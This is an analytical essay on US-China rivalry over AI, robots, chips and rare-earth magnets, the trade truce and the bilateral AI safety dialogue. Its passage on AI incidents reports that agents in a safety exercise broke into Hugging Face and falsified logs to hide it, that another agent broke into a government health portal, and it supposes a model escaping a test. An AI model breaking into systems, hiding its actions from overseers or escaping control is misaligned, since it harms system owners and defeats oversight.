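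China's Commerce Ministry says that legged robots have military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that it will approve export applications that meet its requirements, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). Security is a plausible reason for the controls, but licences also let Beijing delay shipments to American companies, as it did with magnets. Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2 percent after the announcement, which suggests that investors expect the controls to reduce its sales. Beijing now has a way to slow American robotics, much as Washington uses chip controls to slow Chinese AI, but it has not yet used the robot controls for this purpose.

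### Robots that build robots

Robots would affect national power far more if they could build other robots. Factories normally grow only as fast as their owners can find workers and money. If robots could do nearly all the work of mining, building and assembly, more robots would mean more labour to make the next ones, and output could double again and again. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill call this an "industrial explosion" in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

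They expect it to happen in three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce themselves and their factories, and eventually machines build things atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason is that software research needs new ideas, which get harder to find, while a second robot factory can be a copy of the first.

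With steady doubling, the speed soon matters more than the starting number. Suppose one country has ten times as many robots as its rival. Its stock doubles every two years, and the rival's doubles every year. The rival catches up after t years, when

10 × 2^(t/2) = 2^t

so t = 2 × log₂10, or about 6.6 years. By then the larger stock has grown tenfold and the smaller one a hundredfold. Small changes in the assumptions alter the result a lot:

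| Leader's initial advantage | Leader doubles every | Rival doubles every | Rival catches up after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 years | 1 year | 6.6 years |
| 100 times | 2 years | 1 year | 13.3 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 1.5 years | 19.9 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 1 year | Never |

A believer in the AI theory can therefore argue that China's factories are a temporary advantage, which a country with better AI would soon erase. This holds only if better AI lets that country double its stock of robots faster for years. A head start alone would help much less. If American robots became useful nine months before Chinese ones, and both countries then doubled their stocks every year, the United States would have about 1.7 times as many robots as it would if both had started together. China now has about five times as many industrial robots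 as the United States. If that ratio carried over to the new machines, China would still have about three times as many after accounting for the American head start.

China would probably double its robot production faster than the United States at first. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that with unlimited funding, a new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. American companies could convert car plants in 6 to 10 months, which would nearly close the gap for a first wave of production, but they would need new buildings after that.

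The supply of parts would limit how many humanoid robots both countries could build. Every major joint in a humanoid contains a reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's speed into force. Denain and Rivière put the world supply of planetary reducers at about 3 million a year and the number in each robot at 6, which caps production at 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. A surge in demand could raise the cap to between 5 and 15 million a year by 2030. Chinese companies are taking the reducer market from Japanese ones by accepting lower profits and investing heavily, and they are often in the same cities as their customers.

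Recent growth rates are a poor guide to future robot production. Production of humanoid robots has doubled every six months, but it started from a few hundred machines, and most buyers wanted them for research or publicity. Production of robotic arms, which do useful work, doubles about every eight years. In the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with ample government money.

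Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots, and they assume ordinary human managers run the expansion. Superhuman AI might design simpler robots that need fewer reducers, or run a factory so well that these estimates no longer apply. American companies would then have the better chance of doubling faster if China could not copy the AI, though they would still need magnets and motors to start.

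Davidson and MacAskill also ask whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. A government that can override local objections and direct savings into factories would find it easier to build quickly, and China has more suppliers. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead. That estimate seems too high if the growth comes from making more of the same machines, since Qing China had a larger output than Britain and still lost to it.

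### Eight layers of one industry

Goujon and colleagues treat AI as a single industry with eight layers, from minerals to applications. They convert market shares and similar measures into scores from 0 to 4. Their "Other G7+" group covers the rest of the American side, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European Union.

| Layer | United States | Other G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
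| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Communications networks | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In semiconductors, the United States alone barely outscores China. Most of the chip lead attributed to the United States belongs to Taiwanese, South Korean, Japanese and Dutch companies. Averaged over all eight layers, China scores 1.7 and the United States 1.3, while the United States and its partners together score just over 2. Goujon and colleagues conclude that only a coalition can match China's scale. Washington has made a coalition harder to build by classing allied robots as foreign and proposing tariffs on allied goods.

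The scores have two weaknesses. China's 2.7 for AI models reflects how widely people use its open-weight models, which made up 41 percent of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2025. But every model that advanced the frontier since 2023 was American, so someone who thinks only the best model counts would score that layer very differently. Averaging the scores also treats a surplus in one layer as if it could make up for a shortage in another. Spare coal plants cannot replace missing chips, and cloud software cannot replace the germanium used in the core of optical fibre. China controls about 79 percent of the world's germanium.

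The two theories describe parts of the same process by which a country produces advanced AI and useful robots, but they disagree about which missing part a country can do without, and for how long. A new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average, and Wang expects Chinese chips to take at least a decade to catch up. If AI decides the contest within a few years, neither country will have replaced what it lacks, and the United States will need its stocks of magnets and transformers to last until then. In a longer contest, the side that fills its gaps first will have the advantage. American companies can start with mines and factories that are already under construction, while China has to reproduce machines that took Dutch and Japanese engineers decades to develop.

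## Who gains from delay, and what does the truce do to the AI race?

Both governments have used the truce to prepare for more conflict. Just before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced rules to penalise foreign companies that comply with other countries' sanctions, while Congress was pushing the White House towards tougher export controls. Miller argues in the Financial Times that the two governments paused a contest they expect to continue because each thinks it will be stronger later, China thanks to its factories and the United States thanks to AI.

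### Why both might prefer to wait

Suppose the United States and China could fight an all-out technology war over a prize worth 100 points. Each would lose 10 points in the war, whoever won. They agree that their chances today are even, so each expects 40 points from fighting now (half of 100, minus 10). But the United States thinks AI will raise its chance of winning to 70 percent in two years, and China thinks its factories will raise its own to 65 percent.

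| Expected points | Fight now | Wait, by its own forecast | Wait, if the American forecast is right | Wait, if the Chinese forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 60 | 60 | 25 |
| China | 40 | 55 | 20 | 55 |

Both countries choose to wait, but their forecasts add up to 135 percent. Only one country can win the prize, so at least one forecast is wrong. If the American forecast is right, China has turned down 40 points to get 20. Both forecasts could also be wrong, and if the chances are still even in two years, neither country will have gained anything by waiting.

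Waiting needn't involve a mistake if the truce itself is valuable. Suppose trade during the two years is worth 15 points to each country. If each had an even chance of winning, both would get 55 points from waiting, and China would prefer to wait as long as its chance of winning stayed above 35 percent. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) explains Beijing's behaviour at the May summit in roughly this way, arguing that China has economic problems at home and wants to put off new American tariffs and export controls. A government can want more time because it is weak now, even if it doesn't expect to overtake its rival.

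Both forecasts could also be right if the countries wanted different things, such as the best AI models and the biggest factories. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that the two strategies complement each other, and that it was once possible to believe both countries could pursue their strengths and get richer together. He thinks a "structural conflict" now rules this out. If each country wants to be more powerful than the other, he is right that they can't both succeed.

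A truce based on different forecasts can break down when new evidence changes one side's forecast. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars tend to start when both sides are optimistic about fighting. Optimism about the future can delay a conflict, but only while both sides remain optimistic. If China came to accept the American forecast, it would expect 20 points from waiting and 40 from fighting now. A dramatic advance in American AI could therefore end the truce by convincing Beijing that its position will only get worse.

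Short extensions let both governments keep reassessing the truce. In November, China suspended a 24 percent tariff on American goods for only another two months and kept a 10 percent tariff in force, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

### How far ahead are American models?

Estimates of the American lead in AI models range from two or three months to two years. The lowest figure is hard to trace to any published measurement. Dan Wang puts the lead at six to nine months, and Trump puts it at one to two years. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found in 2026 that the best American model scored 2.7 percent higher than the best Chinese one.

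| Estimate of the lead | Source | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 months | Unclear | Unclear |
| 6 to 9 months | Wang | An analyst's overall judgement |
| 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI | How long ago American models reached the level of the best Chinese model |
| 1 to 2 years | Trump | Trump's own impression, with no stated measure |
| 2.7 percent | Stanford | A difference in scores on a public ranking |

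The Stanford figure looks tiny partly because of how the ranking works. People choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and their choices determine ratings like those of chess players. A 2.7 percent gap between ratings near 1,500 is about 40 points, so people prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. The percentage gap means little because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If the organisers added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent without any model getting better or worse. People voting on everyday questions may also fail to notice that one model is much better at long research tasks.

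Estimates of a lead in months can differ because some measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, while others measure how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the leader's models improve by 10 points a month and the follower is where the leader was seven months ago, 70 points behind. If the follower improves by only 5 points a month, it will need 14 months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader will have improved further by then. The same gap could therefore be described accurately as seven months or 14. Trump's estimate could be about right if Chinese progress slows, but public Chinese models have so far improved at roughly the American pace.

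### Distillation

Chinese labs may keep up partly through distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers. This is much cheaper than having a model find good answers by trial and error. It helps especially in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason step by step or use software tools. The lab still needs a capable base model, and a model trained only by imitation will rarely perform much better than the model it imitates.

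In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Before the May summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

It is hard to say how much of China's progress comes from distillation. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, the total would be 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. This comparison understates the value of the exchanges, because a few good examples of reasoning can teach a model more than a large amount of ordinary web text. But Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges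 to DeepSeek and more than 13 million to MiniMax, and DeepSeek's models are no weaker than MiniMax's. Distillation probably shortens the Chinese lag, but Chinese labs must also be doing a lot of good research of their own.

### Models the public cannot use

The lead is also hard to measure because American labs have unreleased models, including those that found the weaknesses in cryptography. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January, spends four months on safety work and releases it in May, and a Chinese lab matches it in November. Comparing public models would show a lag of six months, but the real lag would be ten. Unreleased models are also harder to distill, so the hidden part of the lead may be the most durable. These models could explain why officials with access to secret briefings give higher estimates of the lead than outside analysts do, though Trump also has political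 reasons to give a high number.

Chinese labs may have unreleased models too. Those that publish their weights quickly to win users have less reason to hold models back, but outsiders know little about what they are developing. A lab that holds back a model because it doesn't trust it may also be unable to use it fully. If an American lab can't safely let a model run its own research, building it ten months before a rival is worth much less.

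### Waiting for chips and magnets

China has to wait longest for chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s while they tried to build up their own supply.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output of AI computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's chips would improve, but Nvidia's would improve faster. The optimistic forecast by Goujon and colleagues of more than 6 million Huawei chips in 2027 could still leave a large gap. If each chip had a fifth of the computing power of a good Nvidia chip, 6 million would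 equal 1.2 million of Nvidia's.

Much depends on lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen, but that it had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Factories would then need more years to make chips in large numbers.

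The American wait for magnets may be shorter. MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine, plans to start up a second magnet factory in Texas in 2028 and eventually make 10,000 tonnes a year. The United States imported about 7,000 tonnes a year directly from China from 2022 to 2024, so MP could in principle replace all of it. A German company has opened a smaller plant in South Carolina, and a Canadian company has opened a plant in Estonia.

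These plans have several weak points. Figures for direct magnet imports don't count the magnets inside Chinese motors. China refines nearly all of the dysprosium and terbium that heat-resistant magnets need. It has banned exports of magnet-making technology since 2023, so new factories must get their machines and know-how outside China.

American weapons makers have an earlier deadline. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* notes that from 1 January 2027 they may no longer buy magnets from China. American law had already kept most magnets made in China out of weapons. The new rule also covers magnets whose materials were mined or refined there, so a magnet made in Japan from rare earths refined in China will no longer qualify. The Pentagon can grant exceptions when it can't find a permitted supplier, and it will probably have to, because the ban takes effect at least a year before MP's larger factory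 opens.

| What is missing | Who needs it | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Enough magnets to replace direct imports from China | United States | From 2028, if MP's factory opens on time |
| A new rare-earth mine | United States and its allies | About eight years on average |
| Chips from Chinese extreme-ultraviolet machines | China | 2028 by the official target, 2030 or later by other accounts |
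| Chips close to the best American ones | China | At least a decade, by Wang's estimate |

A truce lasting until 2028 or 2029 would therefore do more to reduce America's most urgent weakness than China's. China's threat to withhold magnets should weaken within a few years, but its shortage of advanced chips will probably last into the 2030s unless Washington relaxes its export controls.

But American dependence can move from one product to another. Miller points out that American industry relies more and more on China for simple chips, the kind whose shortage stopped car plants during the Nexperia dispute. If that continues, the United States could solve its magnet problem and still be as exposed as before. Delay also lets Chinese manufacturers keep taking customers from foreign competitors, and neither MP's factory nor the chip controls would stop that.

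China also has political reasons to wait. Trump is easier for Beijing to deal with than many in Congress, and his term ends in January 2029. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that the midterm elections would add uncertainty for Beijing but that White House decisions would remain influential. Beijing might therefore want the truce to last for the next two years, but want something quite different afterwards.

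### If Beijing adopted the AI theory

Ball's warning that the world would become much more dangerous if China became "AGI-pilled" depends on a race leaving labs less time for safety testing. Suppose a lab needs six months to test a powerful model. It can finish the tests and still release first if it has an eight-month lead, but with only three months it must cut the tests in half or let its rival release first. If the rival isn't trying to build the same thing, the lab can take as long as it likes.

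Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be. The team with the highest skill minus care wins, and the less careful the winner is, the more likely it is to cause a disaster. A team with a skill of 8 can take nearly 3 units of care and still beat a rival with a skill of 5, even if the rival takes none. Against a rival with a skill of 7, it must take less than 1 to be sure of winning.

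The danger in the model rises as the teams become more hostile to each other. It can also rise when they know more about each other's abilities, because a team that learns the race is close has more reason to drop its precautions. The model assumes that the first team to build powerful AI gains an enormous advantage, as the AI theory holds. A government that doubts this has little reason to cut safety tests, so Beijing's doubts may be making American labs safer too.

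Some critics go further and argue that the race is largely an American projection. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first, and that talk of a race could create one. American and British scientists made a similar mistake in the Second World War when they hurried to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which had given up on a large-scale bomb project in 1942. The American project continued even after Allied investigators discovered this in late 1944.

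American policy can also lead Chinese leaders to see advanced AI as the source of national power. They can infer from each new chip control that Washington considers compute decisive, and from speeches about permanent dominance what Washington might do with it. American officials would find it hard to impose effective chip controls without sending some of this message, but they could easily leave out the speeches.

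It is also risky to assume that Beijing is uninterested in superintelligence. After the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its full size only when defectors described it around 1990. If Beijing decided that superintelligence would be decisive, it would have good reason to keep talking about factories and business uses of AI.

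China's position could also change quickly. Several of its labs already want to build AGI, and the Five-Year Plan leaves room for the state to pursue it. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* cites a Reuters report that China will follow its robot controls with export restrictions on some AI products. This may suggest that the government now thinks its AI is worth guarding, though it might only want something else to bargain with. McGuire, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. If the Chinese government thinks it can win the race, it has more reason to enter it.

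The Soviet comparison is imperfect because laboratories that grow bacteria are easier to hide than data centres. American agencies might miss a Chinese decision to build superintelligence but would probably notice the extra chips and electricity within months. That should leave time to respond if the American lead is a year or more, but it might not if the lead is only two or three months.

Washington could reduce both risks by protecting its labs from theft and watching China's data centres closely, and neither step would frighten Beijing much. A crash programme to reach superintelligence first would be a good response if China were racing, but a serious mistake if it weren't.

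### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

Xi and Trump agreed in September to talk regularly about AI. Before their summit in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said people must always keep AI under control.

The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another session in November, and to a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence (SI)" and the Chinese one to AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but Chinese officials still write "AI".

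Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, lead the dialogue and held its first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men are also their countries' chief trade negotiators, which gives the dialogue access to the presidents but means the same people are handling AI risks and disputes over soybeans and tariffs. Bessent has suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

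### What would count as an incident?

The governments have not explained which incidents would require a message or what it would have to contain, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Several American analysts gave VOA their views on this. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who specialises in China, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. Kyle Chan expects both sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and says anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

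Such accidents have already happened. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese systems, neither government would have a clear way to convince the other that the breach wasn't a deliberate attack.

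A message sent within hours could help a great deal in that situation, but only if the government sending it had learned of the accident by then. Triolo argues that each country would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents to the government, and that the two governments would then need a common threshold and technical staff.

A warning could also reveal secrets. If an unreleased American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network, Beijing would learn from an honest warning that the model existed and what it could do. Trump said in September that he wasn't looking to "open it up" because the United States was so far ahead, according to CBS News. Officials who share his view would be tempted to send vague warnings or none.

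Some have compared the new channel to the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which worked because both governments were willing to use it. China has sometimes refused to take American calls. In February 2023, its defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. If trade relations broke down, Beijing might also be slow to answer a message about AI.

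### The November talks

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could make models on both sides safer while revealing fairly little about their capabilities. The model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests this is the better kind of information to exchange. Bessent didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet.

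At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in writing, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how it would check compliance.

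In 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding is broader but vaguer. A general could satisfy it by approving a list of 500 targets chosen by AI without examining each one, so it restricts very little of what armies do with AI today.

The Taiwanese news outlet UDN reported that the next session of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published any results by 5 December, so it isn't clear whether the officials met, or whether they agreed on what counts as an incident.

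None of these talks limits how much compute either country uses or how powerful its models become. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", although he thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead. On 20 November Trump said the two countries could develop safeguards together and repeated his slogan about winning, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

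The truce may even help the United States in the AI race, because American data centres can keep buying Chinese electrical equipment while the chip controls remain in force. It also postpones new tariffs for China and gives China time to develop its own chips. The truce's main benefit for safety is regular meetings between officials from both countries, and those meetings depend on the same negotiators who must renew the truce by 10 January.
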